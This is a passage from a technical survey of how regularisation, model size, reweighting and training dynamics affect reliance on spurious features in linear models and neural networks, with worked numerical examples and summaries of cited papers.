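The best penalty can easily differ between the two settings, because real weights rarely look like draws from an equal-variance prior. Suppose that the label depends only on the first core input, which has a correlation of 0.95 with its partner, and that the other 399 pairs are uncorrelated. On ordinary data the best penalty is about 0.25, which lowers the excess loss from 0.167 to 0.124. If the first pair then becomes independent, the same penalty gives an excess loss of 0.48, compared with 0.17 for no penalty. The best penalty for the independent data is about 0.001.

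Nearly all the random error here comes from the 798 irrelevant inputs, so a fairly heavy penalty improves predictions on ordinary data. In the one relevant pair, the penalty also shifts weight from the core input to its partner, leaving 0.48 on the core input and 0.36 on the partner. The two inputs are nearly interchangeable on ordinary data, so the shift adds little error there and is hard to detect with an ordinary test set.

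I regard this as the more realistic warning of the two examples, since backgrounds probably differ in how closely they follow the foreground.

 

Timmermans and Alvarez show the same dependence in ordinary data. With ten examples and five inputs of variance 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the best penalty changed with the input that the label depended on.

In *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022) looked for conditions under which the two losses move together as the penalty varies. In one of their models, the data vary equally along some directions and not at all along the others, and the shift changes which directions those are. The expected losses in this model are linearly related if training data are unlimited and the true weights are random with no preferred direction. They also found a roughly linear relation between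 the errors of object detectors on two collections of photographs.

In the running example, the variances are unequal, and the losses on ordinary data and on independent draws share only the location of their minimum. The models at λ = 0 and λ = 0.48 have nearly the same loss on ordinary data, 0.167 and 0.164, but losses of 0.463 and 0.364 on independent draws. With an ordinary test set, we would find the best penalty here but could not rank the others by their loss on independent draws.

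For linear probes, *Pretty Linear Liars* recommends choosing the penalty based on the results of interventions on the network, not on prediction error. In both of its networks, those results first improved and then worsened as the penalty grew.

One alternative to shrinking the low-variance directions is to drop them. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) describes a shift that greatly increases the variance along such directions, much as breaking the correlation increases the variance of the differences between paired inputs. The paper proves that under this shift the excess loss of ridge regression falls no faster than 1/√n, while principal component regression, which keeps only the high-variance directions, does better. Dropping directions can work only if they hold little of the signal. In the running example they hold half of it, so principal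 component regression would split each core weight equally between the two inputs. C would be 0.4, and the excess loss on independent draws would be at least 0.5.

### Negative penalties

If a penalty creates the reliance, a *negative* penalty, which rewards large weights, might reduce it. Kim and Oh (2025), in *A Ridge Too Far*, show that a negative penalty enlarges the weights most along low-variance directions, reversing the unequal shrinkage that moves weight onto s. But the problem has a unique solution only while the penalty's size stays below the smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance. According to *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints* (2026), this limit can make a negative penalty too weak even when its sign is right.

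Patil and colleagues prove that when examples outnumber inputs, the best penalty is never negative, however the inputs' covariance changes, as long as the true weights stay the same. In the running example, least squares already gives s an average weight of zero, so a negative penalty would push that average below zero and add random error. A negative penalty can be best if the true weights change, for example by doubling.

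With more inputs than examples, the fit shrinks the weights even at λ = 0, and a negative penalty can cancel some of that shrinkage. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) similarly concludes that when noise in the data shrinks the weights, the best penalty is the usual one minus that shrinkage. Patil and colleagues show that a negative penalty can be best if the training inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances, the noise is low, and the new data vary most along the direction of the true weights. But if the new inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances, the best penalty is positive even with more inputs than examples. The running example shifts to such inputs, so a negative penalty might lower C there but would not minimise the loss.

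They also predicted the numerical value of handwritten digits from their pixels, removing more and more digits from the test data. The best penalty was 1.03 with all digits present, 0.48 without the fours, zero without the threes and fours, and −0.48 without the twos, threes and fours. The best penalty therefore depends on how the test data differ from the training data, which the person fitting the model may not know in advance.

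### When the model changes the data

Sometimes the deployed model causes the shift, as when loan applicants adapt to a scoring rule. Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2025), in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, study this case with core and spurious features. Each deployment changes how strongly the inputs affect the labels, in proportion to the model's own weights, and the next model trains on the new labels. They test the final model on the original data, with the correlation between x and s intact.

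With unlimited data and a weak feedback effect, the best penalty is proportional to the average strength of the feedback on the core features. If the feedback strengthens existing trends, the weights grow from one deployment to the next, and a penalty counteracts this growth. Correlation with spurious features lowers the best penalty. Cyffers and colleagues call this reduction mild, but at the running example's correlation of 0.8, their formula gives a penalty only 36% as large as the best one without correlation.

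A single penalty applies to the weights on both the core features x and the spurious features s. When there are more inputs than examples and little noise, the best penalty rises if feedback strengthens x and falls if it strengthens s.

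## Why do larger models rely on it without a penalty?

An overparameterised model has more adjustable weights than training examples, so it can usually fit those examples exactly in infinitely many ways. Training tends to favour the fit with the smallest weights, which moves weight onto the spurious feature s much as a ridge penalty does. Bombari and Mondelli prove that a very wide model can predict like a ridge regression even at λ = 0, but their result does not show that reliance keeps growing with size. The best-known evidence that size makes the problem worse comes from classification, and it depends on how much each example counts in training.

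### More inputs than examples

Suppose a linear model has two inputs, one core and one spurious, and a single training example with a core value of 1, a spurious value of 0.8 and a label of 1. The true weights of 1 and 0 fit the example exactly, but so do weights of about 0.61 and 0.49. The squares of the second pair add up to about 0.61, compared with 1 for the true weights. Minimum-norm interpolation gives the second pair because it is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent on the squared error reaches the same solution if the weights start at zero.

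When the number of examples, n, is less than the number of inputs, 800, the data determine the weights along only n directions, and minimum-norm interpolation puts no weight along the others. In the running example, the inputs vary most along the sums of the pairs, so those n directions capture the sums better than the differences. The fit therefore keeps more of the true weight along the sums than along the differences, which puts some weight on s. A ridge penalty had the same effect because it shrank the weights along the sums and differences unequally.

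The formula for C covers this case too. At λ = 0, the equation for the effective penalty τ requires the effective degrees of freedom to equal n. They can never exceed the number of inputs, so with 2,000 examples no positive τ solves the equation, and τ is zero. With fewer than 800 examples there is a positive solution. (Theorem 1 assumes that λ is positive, but the result by Han and Xu behind it also covers minimum-norm interpolation.)

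| Training examples | τ at λ = 0 | Average weight on x | Average weight on s | C | Excess loss, x and s correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 600 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| 400 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 200 | 2.44 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 6.39 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.86 |

With twice as many inputs as examples, τ is 0.6. The average weights are then the same as with 2,000 examples and a ridge penalty of 0.48, and C is at its maximum of 0.20. With four times as many inputs as examples, C falls to 0.14, but only because all the weights shrink. The ratio of the weight on s to the weight on x rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

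The loss is highest at 600 examples, where the model predicts worse than one that always outputs the mean. When inputs barely outnumber examples, an exact fit to noisy labels needs large, erratic weights.

With 400 examples, C is already at its peak without an explicit penalty, so any positive λ lowers it. The penalty that predicts best, λ = 0.5, reduces the excess loss from 0.72 to 0.50 and C from 0.20 to 0.17. In the earlier case with plenty of data (2,000 examples), the best penalty raised C from 0 to 0.14.

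### Extra inputs that act as a penalty

A larger model usually has more features rather than fewer examples, so we return to 2,000 examples and add 96,000 inputs, each with a variance of 0.01 and uncorrelated with everything else. These inputs carry no information about the label, but they let the model fit every training example exactly.

For each example, the extra inputs form a vector with a squared length of about 96,000 × 0.01 = 960, nearly perpendicular to the vectors of the other examples. If the original 800 weights leave an error of e on that example, extra weights with a total squared size of e²/960 can remove it while barely changing any other prediction. Minimum-norm interpolation therefore minimises

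(sum of squared original weights) + (sum of squared errors left by them)/960

Multiplying this by 960/2000 gives the average squared error plus 0.48 times the squared weights. That is the ridge objective with λ = 0.48, the penalty at which C peaks. In general, the hidden penalty is the total variance of the weak inputs divided by n.

*Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect in benign overfitting, where a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well. Along the few high-variance directions, the interpolator has the same systematic error as a ridge regression whose penalty is proportional to the total variance of the remaining directions.

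### A wide random network as a ridge regression

To vary a model's size without changing its inputs, Bombari and Mondelli use a random features model. This is a two-layer neural network whose first layer stays random. It multiplies the inputs z, which are x and s stacked together, by a fixed random matrix V, and applies a nonlinear activation function φ to each of the p results. Training fits only the p weights in the last step:

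f(z) = φ(Vz)ᵀθ

Hermite polynomials separate the activation φ into a linear part and a nonlinear part. The first three are h₁(t) = t, h₂(t) = (t² − 1)/√2 and h₃(t) = (t³ − 3t)/√6. For a standard normal t, each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. The Hermite coefficient μk is the average of φ(t)hk(t) over the same t. So μ1 is the slope of the linear part, and μ̃² = μ2² + μ3² + … is the variance of the nonlinear part.

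Theorem 2 states that a very wide random features model, fitted with ridge penalty λ, makes nearly the same predictions as a linear ridge regression on z with penalty

λ̃ = 2μ̃²d/(μ1²n) + 2dλ/(μ1²p)

Here d is the number of core inputs, so 2d is the total number of inputs. The first term does not contain λ and is positive for any nonlinear activation, so even without an explicit penalty, the model relies on s as much as a penalised linear regression does.

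The proof starts from the matrix of similarities between training examples, ΦΦᵀ/p, where each row of Φ holds one example's random features. In high dimensions this matrix is close to

μ1² ZZᵀ/(2d) + μ̃² I

Two different examples are almost perpendicular. In the running example, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.04. The linear part of the activation preserves that small similarity, while the nonlinear part raises it to the third power or higher, which leaves almost nothing. (The theorem assumes an odd activation, so there is no squared term.) But an example's similarity to itself stays at about 1 whatever the power, so the nonlinear part adds μ̃² to the diagonal of the matrix of similarities, just as ridge regression adds a constant there. Like the 96,000 weak inputs, the nonlinear parts of the features help the model fit individual examples and do little else.

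The second step shows that the nonlinear part of a *new* example's features hardly affects its prediction. The third step shows that, outside the similarity matrix, the nonlinear part of the training features hardly matters either. What remains is

zᵀZᵀ(ZZᵀ + nλ̃I)⁻¹Y

which is the ridge prediction. The two terms of λ̃ come from dividing the similarity matrix, with the explicit penalty nλ/p added to its diagonal, by μ1²/(2d).

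Earlier work had shown that the two kinds of model have matching errors. For instance, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, found that an infinitely wide random features model has the same error as a ridge regression whose penalty contains the ratio μ̃²/μ1². This holds even on shifted data, provided that the shift preserves the overall scale of the inputs. But C depends on the predictions themselves, so matching errors are not enough to determine it. Theorem 2 compares individual predictions. It also allows the new example to have a different covariance from the training data, and computing C requires this because C pairs s with an independent draw of x.

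The guarantee is only asymptotic. Its error bound includes a term of order (log d)^(3/2)/d^(1/8). If the constant is 1, this term falls below 1 only when d reaches about 10²⁰, so evidence about realistic sizes has to come from simulations.

The first term of λ̃ also does not depend on the width p. The theorem requires p to grow faster than n log⁴ n, and in that regime widening the model further does not increase its reliance on s if λ is zero. If λ is positive and fixed, the second term shrinks as p grows, so the effective penalty falls. The theorem therefore explains why wide models rely on s, but it does not imply that doubling the width of an already wide model increases that reliance.

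### Two activations and a trained network

Bombari and Mondelli tested the formula with 20,000 random features, 2,000 examples and normally distributed data with 400 core inputs. They compared the common activation tanh with a nearly linear one, h₁ + 0.1h₃. The ratio μ̃²/μ1² is roughly 0.1 for tanh and 0.01 for the nearly linear one, so at λ = 0 the effective penalties are about 0.05 and 0.005. C was clearly positive for tanh and close to zero for the nearly linear activation, and the formula gives 0.16 and 0.02 for this experiment's covariances.

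Both models had the same number of weights, ten times the number of examples. Reliance evidently depends both on a model's size and on how much of its extra capacity consists of features that can fit single examples.

As λ grew, C went to zero faster for tanh than for the other activation, which Bombari and Mondelli attribute to tanh's higher effective penalty. At large λ, nearly all of the difference in effective penalty comes from the second term, because μ1² is about 0.37 for tanh and 1 for the other activation.

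They also trained both layers of a two-layer network with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, on Color-MNIST and on CIFAR-10 images of boats and trucks. With heavy penalties, the network behaved much like linear regression. But with λ near zero, C remained substantial, whereas it had almost vanished in linear regression on Color-MNIST.

This agrees with the random features model, but Theorem 2 does not cover it, since ReLU is not an odd function and the first layer was no longer random. The experiment also varied the penalty, not the width. Some of the remaining C may also come from unfinished training, because stopping gradient descent early has an effect similar to a ridge penalty. The network made 1,000 passes over the data in batches of 1,000, which is only 1,000 updates if the Color-MNIST training set had its default size of 1,000 images.

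The linear regression on Color-MNIST shows why counting weights can be misleading. It had about 2,350 inputs and either 1,000 or 2,000 images, so by that count it was overparameterised, yet C was close to zero at small penalties. Many of the inputs are constant or nearly so, because red and blue digits leave the green channel empty and pixels near the border are almost always black. The low-variance directions therefore probably add up to very little variance, which would make the hidden penalty small.

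### Size and reweighting in classification

In 2020 experiments on overparameterisation, Sagawa and colleagues found a much larger effect of model size. They trained classifiers with reweighting, dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the data so that each group, a combination of label and spurious attribute, counted equally.

One task was to recognise blonde hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with few blonde men. The model was a 10-layer image network with widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, the model was a logistic regression on up to 10,000 random ReLU features, computed from the output of a fixed pretrained image network. The third dataset was synthetic, with core inputs much noisier than the spurious ones.

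| Worst-group test error | Best small model, reweighted | Large models, reweighted | Unweighted models of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | above 60% | above 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |
| Synthetic data | 28.5% | about 55% | above 48% |

Average error fell as model size increased on all three datasets. On the worst group, however, the large reweighted models did about as badly as models without reweighting. Increasing the size seems to have cancelled the benefit of reweighting, while the unweighted models already did poorly on this group when small.

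### The memorisation argument

The large models classified every training example correctly, including the rare groups, and still failed on new examples from those groups. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorisation, because the models fit the rare examples using patterns that do not generalise.

Reweighting the training examples has no effect on a model that fits them all perfectly. If some set of coefficients classifies every training example correctly, logistic regression without a penalty converges to the max-margin classifier, the one that does so with the smallest coefficients for a given margin. Multiplying the loss of some examples by ten doesn't change which classifier that is. The same holds for minimum-norm interpolation in regression, where all training errors are zero however the examples are weighted.

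The preference for small weights then determines which feature the model uses. Memorising an example takes extra weight, so the model with fewer examples to memorise tends to have the smaller weights. In the synthetic data, 300 of the 3,000 training examples have a spurious attribute that contradicts the label. A model that uses the spurious inputs has to memorise those 300. The best model that uses only the noisy core inputs gets about 16% of examples wrong and would have to memorise some 480. (This is a rough count, since both models would also have to adjust examples that they classify correctly but with too small a margin.)

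If the groups were equally large, the spurious model would have to memorise 1,500 examples, while the core model would still have to memorise only 480. In the simulations, large models beat all the smaller ones when half of the examples were in the majority groups. Small models beat large ones only if the spurious inputs were at least as clean as the core inputs, because noisier spurious inputs would force the spurious model to memorise many majority examples too. Replacing the spurious inputs with pure noise also removed the harm from increasing model size.

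A theorem makes the argument precise for a linear classifier with one core input, one spurious input and N weak noise inputs that it can use to memorise examples. The squared size of the weights grows with the number of minority examples if the model uses the spurious input, and with the number of all examples if it uses the core input. When N is large enough, the worst-group error is at least 2/3, while a reweighted model without noise inputs can have a worst-group error below 1/4. But the theorem requires at least 99.95% of the examples to be in the majority groups, compared with 90% in the simulations.

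### Why subsampling beat reweighting

Subsampling randomly discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. This left Sagawa and colleagues with only 3.4% of the CelebA data and 4.6% of Waterbirds. When trained on these subsamples, larger models had lower average and worst-group error than smaller ones. On CelebA, a large model trained on the subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small reweighted model, and their average errors were nearly equal at 11.1% and 11.3%. The best unweighted model had an average error of 4.6%, so low worst-group error still came with higher average error.

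Reweighting leaves the number of examples to memorise unchanged, but subsampling removes most of the majority examples that a core-based model would have to memorise. In regression terms, balancing the groups removes the correlation in the training data between s and the label, which C depends on. Reweighting would do the same only if the model still had training errors for the weights to act on.

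The advantage of subsampling therefore depends on the model fitting every example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study models with fewer features than examples, as often happens when someone retrains only the last layer of a large network. They consider two classes of unequal size, without a spurious attribute, and derive the weight on the rare class that equalises the two error rates under squared loss. If π is the rare class's share, R the ratio of the common class to the rare one, and δ the number of features per example, the weight is

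R + (R − 1) δ/(2π − δ)

With a rare class of 20% and one feature for every five examples, the corrected weight is 7, whereas the usual weight is the class ratio of 4. At the signal strength in the paper's illustration, its formulas give a worst-class error of 5.5% with the corrected weight and 9.1% with subsampling, which discards data that this model can use. As δ approaches 2π, the required weight grows without limit, and beyond that point no weight equalises the classes. Reweighting can therefore fail for a rare class well before the model has as many features as examples.

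Balanced data can even be harmful when the core rule is hard to learn. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) to tell whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. The spurious feature was whether the largest integer is odd. They tested each model on sequences where this shortcut always gives the wrong answer, and counted a training run as successful if it ever reached 100% accuracy on them.

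| Training examples where the shortcut is right | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 runs | 0 of 30 runs |
| 70% | 2 of 30 runs | 13 of 30 runs |
| 90% | 0 of 30 runs | 23 of 30 runs |

Chou and Hoang propose that the larger model first learns the shortcut so well that the examples that fit it produce almost no gradient. The exceptions then dominate training and push the model towards the true rule. They present this explanation as consistent with their measurements but have not tested it by intervention.

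At 50%, the shortcut carries no information about the label in training, so the failures there probably come from difficulty learning the sum rule, not from reliance on the shortcut. Every condition had 16,384 training examples, so the experiment tests the effect of balance without the data loss that subsampling causes. The result is a counterexample to the idea that balanced data are always best, but it comes from a small artificial task with a noiseless core rule.

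### Where the two explanations meet

The weak noise inputs in the classification theorem serve the same purpose as the 96,000 extra inputs in the regression. If the noise inputs have total variance v and the loss is the squared error, memorising an error of e takes a squared weight of e²/v, and the model behaves like a ridge regression with a penalty of v/n. Both explanations therefore assume that the model has features that can fit single examples and a bias towards small weights.

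In the regression, s adds nothing to the prediction once x is known, so the reliance on s disappears as the hidden penalty goes to zero. In the synthetic classification data, the spurious inputs do improve prediction, so an unweighted model would use them even with unlimited data. A regression does the same when its core feature contains measurement error.

So an explicit penalty can have opposite effects. In linear regression with plenty of data, it creates the reliance. In the large reweighted classifiers of Sagawa and colleagues, a strong penalty reduced the worst-group error because it kept the model from fitting every example, so the group weights could still affect the fit. The large models without reweighting did badly at every penalty strength.

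Worst-group error is also a different measure from C. It can rise for reasons other than reliance, so its increase from 25.6% to above 60% does not show that C rose. Reliance is still the likely cause, given the simulations in which noise replaced the spurious inputs.

### When size helps

Without reweighting, larger models often do at least as well on the worst group. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the width and depth of several kinds of image and language networks and found no setting where size hurt. On Waterbirds, increasing the depth of pretrained networks from 18 to 152 layers lowered the worst-group error by about 18%. Networks trained from scratch had roughly the same error at every size, which suggests that the improvement came from better pretrained features rather than the number of weights.

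LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, likewise found that larger pretrained models generally do better on the worst group, but only with a suitable method of balancing the classes. On CelebA, giving more weight to the rare class worked early in training but failed later, probably because the model overfitted the few blonde men. Discarding examples from the larger class worked better there. On Waterbirds, discarding made the worst group's results worse, because the larger class, landbirds, includes a rare group, landbirds on water, and most of that group was discarded too. Balancing by group, as in the 2020 experiments, avoids this problem but requires group labels.

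Theory also gives reasons to expect larger models to do better under covariate shift, where the distribution of the inputs changes but their relation to the label does not. Breaking the correlation between x and s is such a shift. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that once a random features model without a penalty has more features than examples, adding features never increases its error on shifted data. If the shift is hard, meaning it puts more variance where the training data had little, the gap between shifted and unshifted error doesn't grow either. The proof assumes random true weights, and the result for the gap also needs a condition on the scale of the inputs, which holds in the running example because every input keeps a variance of 1. The comparison starts from models that can barely fit the training data, where the error is highest, so a well-chosen small model may still do better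 than a large one.

*On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for random ReLU features under benign overfitting. In this setting, the excess loss on ordinary data goes to zero but the loss on shifted data does not, though adding parameters reduces it considerably.

These results are compatible with Theorem 2, because a hidden penalty, like an explicit one, can increase reliance on s and still improve predictions. In the running example, a very wide tanh model without a penalty acts like ridge regression with λ̃ of about 0.05. Its C is 0.09, but its excess loss when x and s are independent is 0.27, compared with 0.46 for least squares on the original inputs.

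Whether a shift does harm depends on which directions gain or lose variance. Mallinar and colleagues show that for minimum-norm interpolation, each direction's contribution to the random error scales with the ratio of its variance in the new data to its variance in the training data. They call a shift malignant if it raises the loss and beneficial if it lowers it. In their experiments on real photographs, adding noise to the test images raised the loss of linear interpolators, and blurring the images lowered it.

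## Do trained neural networks behave the same way?

Trained neural networks share some of the behaviour of linear regression. They tend to learn strong, simple features first, and a strong spurious correlation slows their learning of the core feature. But a network can fail to use a core feature it is able to learn, even with noiseless labels, unlimited data and no penalty.

Linear regression and random features models only learn weights for fixed features. A neural network also learns the features, and what it learns first affects what it learns next.

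### Why gradient descent fits high-variance directions first

Order already matters in linear regression if training stops early. Suppose the weights start at zero, the data are unlimited, and gradient descent reduces half the average squared error in very small steps. Each step moves the weights θ in the direction Σ(θ* − θ). Along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue e, the gap between the weight and its true value shrinks at rate e. After a training time t (the step size times the number of steps), the model has therefore recovered a fraction

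1 − exp(−et)

of the true weight. High-variance directions come first because an error in their weights causes larger prediction errors, and so a larger gradient.

In the running example, gradient descent recovers 90% of the weight along the sums of the pairs by t = 1.3, but takes until t = 11.5 to do the same along the differences. In the meantime, these two parts of the weight don't cancel on the spurious feature s.

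| Training time t | Average weight on x | Average weight on s | C | Excess loss, x and s correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 1.37 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00003 |

Moving up the table is like raising a ridge penalty. C rises and then falls, while the weight on s relative to x increases towards 0.8. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, make this comparison precise by matching a training time t with a penalty λ = 1/t. They prove that the error of the early-stopped weights is then at most 1.69 times that of ridge, for any inputs.

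The factor comes from comparing how much of the weight along a direction each method keeps. Early stopping always keeps more than ridge, so its systematic error is smaller. But it keeps at most 1.30 times as much, so its random error is at most 1.69 (1.30²) times as large.

Methods with similar total error can rely on the spurious feature to different degrees. C peaks at 0.27 with gradient descent but never exceeds 0.20 with ridge, whatever the penalty. When C peaks, gradient descent has recovered 92% of the weight along the sums and 24% along the differences, compared with 75% and 25% for ridge, so the two pieces cancel less with gradient descent.

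The spurious feature also slows the learning of the core feature. Without s, the core weight would reach 0.95 at t = 3. With s, it takes until t = 11.5, because the model has to learn from the difference between the two features, which has low variance. At a correlation of 0.95, it would take until t = 46. The weight on s still returns to zero eventually.

### Gradient starvation

The delay can last longer in classification, where networks usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability the model gives to the correct class. An example's gradient is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong class, so once the model is 99% sure of the right answer, the example has a fiftieth of the influence it had when the model was guessing between two classes. If the water in a photograph is enough for a confident correct answer, the model learns little about the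 boat from that photograph.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for this effect, in a setting where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) defined it formally, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a very wide network trained on cross-entropy with a ridge penalty, when two features have unequal strength and are slightly coupled. The result is about the fully trained model, so starvation can last beyond early training. But the proof treats the network as linear in its weights, which means the features stay fixed during training.

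In one example, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between two classes of points shaped like interlocking crescents. When the experimenters shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training and the usual forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

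In another experiment, networks were trained on coloured digits, with a colour that matched the label in 80 to 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The standard network classified 23.7% of the test images correctly. Penalising large outputs instead of large weights, which keeps the network from making overly confident predictions from colour, raised this to 68.4%. The second network still used colour. When the images contained colour and no digit, both networks followed the colour equally often, but only the second did so with low confidence. It had also learned the digit's shape, which usually outweighed the colour.

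This test favours the remedy, since the experimenters tuned all methods on the test environment. The colour is also not strictly spurious. A quarter of the labels are wrong, and the colour follows these noisy labels, so it carries information that the digit lacks. Using the colour would therefore help a network predict the labels even without starvation.

### Learning a simple and a complex feature together

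Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied the order in which neural networks learn features, using features whose difficulty they could control. Their main example is parity, the product of several coordinates that are each +1 or −1. Parity becomes much harder to learn as the number of coordinates grows, because knowing all but one of them gives no information about the product. In one setting, the core feature was the parity of ten coordinates, the spurious feature was the parity of four others, and the two agreed in 90% of examples.

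The network learned the spurious parity first, and this slowed its learning of the core parity. Let π be the minority share, the fraction of examples in which the spurious feature contradicts the label. (The papers use λ or α for this share or its complement.) A network that has learned only the spurious feature, and learned it as well as possible, gives the wrong class a probability of π on majority examples and 1 − π on minority ones. Averaged over both groups, the gradient for the core feature is then

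4π(1 − π)

times what it would be without the correlation. This factor is 0.36 for a minority share of 10% and 0.04 for 1%.

The factor 4π(1 − π) also appears in the linear theory. The correlation between the two features is r = 1 − 2π, so this factor equals 1 − r², the variance left in s once the core feature is known. Repeating the calculation with squared error gives the same factor, so this slowdown does not depend on cross-entropy.

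In experiments with fresh data at every step, the delay changed little until the correlation passed a threshold, then rose steeply. Even when the minority group made up 1% of the data, the network eventually learned the core parity perfectly. On limited datasets, slower learning led to worse final performance.

The network also kept the spurious feature after it had learned the core one. Most neurons specialised in one feature or the other. The spurious neurons persisted when the correlation was strong but faded when the features agreed in only about 60% of examples.

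Qiu and colleagues explain this in terms of how much the two groups of neurons contribute to the output. With no core contribution, the spurious contribution that minimizes the loss is log((1 − π)/π), or 2.2 for a 10% minority. As the core contribution grows, this optimum falls toward half that value, 1.1. The paper gives the limit as zero, but setting the derivative of its loss to zero gives half the initial value. The remaining spurious contribution makes the network more confident on majority examples, but it doesn't change the predicted class once the core contribution is larger.

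Networks sometimes learn the spurious and core features at the same time rather than in separate phases. Qiu and colleagues found this with "staircase" functions, in which learning the simple terms helps the network learn the harder ones.

### A linear shortcut next to an XOR

These analyses assume either fixed features or a network that has already learned the shortcut. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow a two-layer network from its random starting weights as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers. SGD updates the weights on small batches of examples.

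Each input has d coordinates, each either +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two, which is 1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. The third coordinate is the spurious feature s. It equals the label in the majority group and has the opposite sign in the minority group, which makes up a fraction π of the data. The other coordinates are random.

Neither core coordinate is correlated with the label by itself, so a linear regression would put no weight on them and a weight of 1 − 2π on s, however much data it had. The usual measures of a spurious feature also fail here. The covariance matrix of the inputs is the identity, so s has the same variance as every other coordinate and no linear correlation with the core ones. The feature s is easier to learn because its relation to the label is linear.

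A two-layer network with ReLU activations can compute XOR exactly with four neurons. In 2024, Margalit Glasgow proved that when the data contain no shortcut, SGD learns XOR from a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. LaBonte and Muthukumar study the case with a shortcut and divide training with step size η into three phases.

In the first phase, each neuron's input weight on s comes to have the same sign as its output weight. If the signs start out opposite, the neuron responds to s in the wrong direction, and the gradient pushes the input weight through zero. This takes only about √(log d/d)/η steps, because the weight on any single coordinate starts out very small.

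The weight on s then grows exponentially for about log log d/η steps, because a larger output weight increases the gradient on the input weight, and vice versa. The signal, the part of a neuron's weights that helps compute the XOR, can also grow by a constant factor per step, but its initial gradient is smaller by a factor of √d. This is because the signal affects the average gradient only on examples where it determines whether the neuron is active, and such examples are rare at first. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions almost always follow s.

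The last phase is the longest, at roughly log d/η steps. The network now classifies majority examples correctly by a large margin and misclassifies minority examples by about the same margin. The gradient from majority examples shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, so s grows more slowly and the signal almost stops growing.

At the end of this phase, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on majority examples and to 0 on minority examples, which is worse than guessing, as d grows, with probability tending to 1. By then, it has trained for about as long as it would have needed to learn the XOR without the shortcut.

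The theorem requires the minority share π to be much smaller than 1/log d, so π must shrink to zero as d grows. The network gets minority examples wrong, so they keep a strong gradient, which pushes the weight on s down. By the end of the last phase, the gradient from a majority example has fallen to around 1/log d. If π were larger than that, the minority's combined gradient would exceed the majority's, and the weight on s would stop growing.

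This result is stronger than a comparison of initial speeds because it tracks both layers until the network could have learned the XOR. It still describes the network at only one moment and does not show that longer training would fail. The proof also assumes inputs of +1 and −1, fresh examples in every batch, and a single spurious feature.

### When the minority share stays constant

The network may recover when the minority share is constant, though LaBonte and Muthukumar call their evidence for this preliminary. In their simulations of ten-neuron networks with 100 coordinates and a large enough minority share, the weight on s rose and then fell, and several neurons picked up the XOR signal around step 500. Networks with 50 neurons and a large minority share eventually classified both groups perfectly.

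The spurious feature remained. As in the parity experiments, some neurons carried the signal and others carried s.

They also analyse a simplified model with one representative neuron. The contribution of s settles at γ = log((1 − π)/π), where the pushes from the two groups balance. The signal then grows exponentially at rate 2π(1 − π)γ until it overtakes s. If the signal starts at 0.001, the formula gives these waiting times:

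| Minority share π | Time until the signal overtakes s | Steps at η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 370 |
| 1% | 84 | 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 570 | 11,400 |

In this model, the reliance on the spurious feature comes from unfinished training, and a smaller minority mainly increases the training time needed to remove it. But the model assumes that a single neuron carries both features and that its output weight is tied to its weight on s. In the simulations, separate neurons carried the two features, so the model's training times are rough estimates at best.

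### Which feature starts faster

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) derives a condition under which a network learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature at the very start of training. The derivation uses the kernel regime, the limit of very wide networks whose features barely change, and assumes that separate weights process the core and spurious features.

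At the start, the network's average output is zero, so every example pulls equally hard towards its label. All examples pull the core part in the right direction, but the minority cancels some of the majority's pull on the spurious part. If βc and βs are the strengths of the two features, the core part starts to learn at speed βc/2 and the spurious part at speed βs(1 − 2π)/2. The spurious feature is faster if

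βs(1 − 2π) > βc

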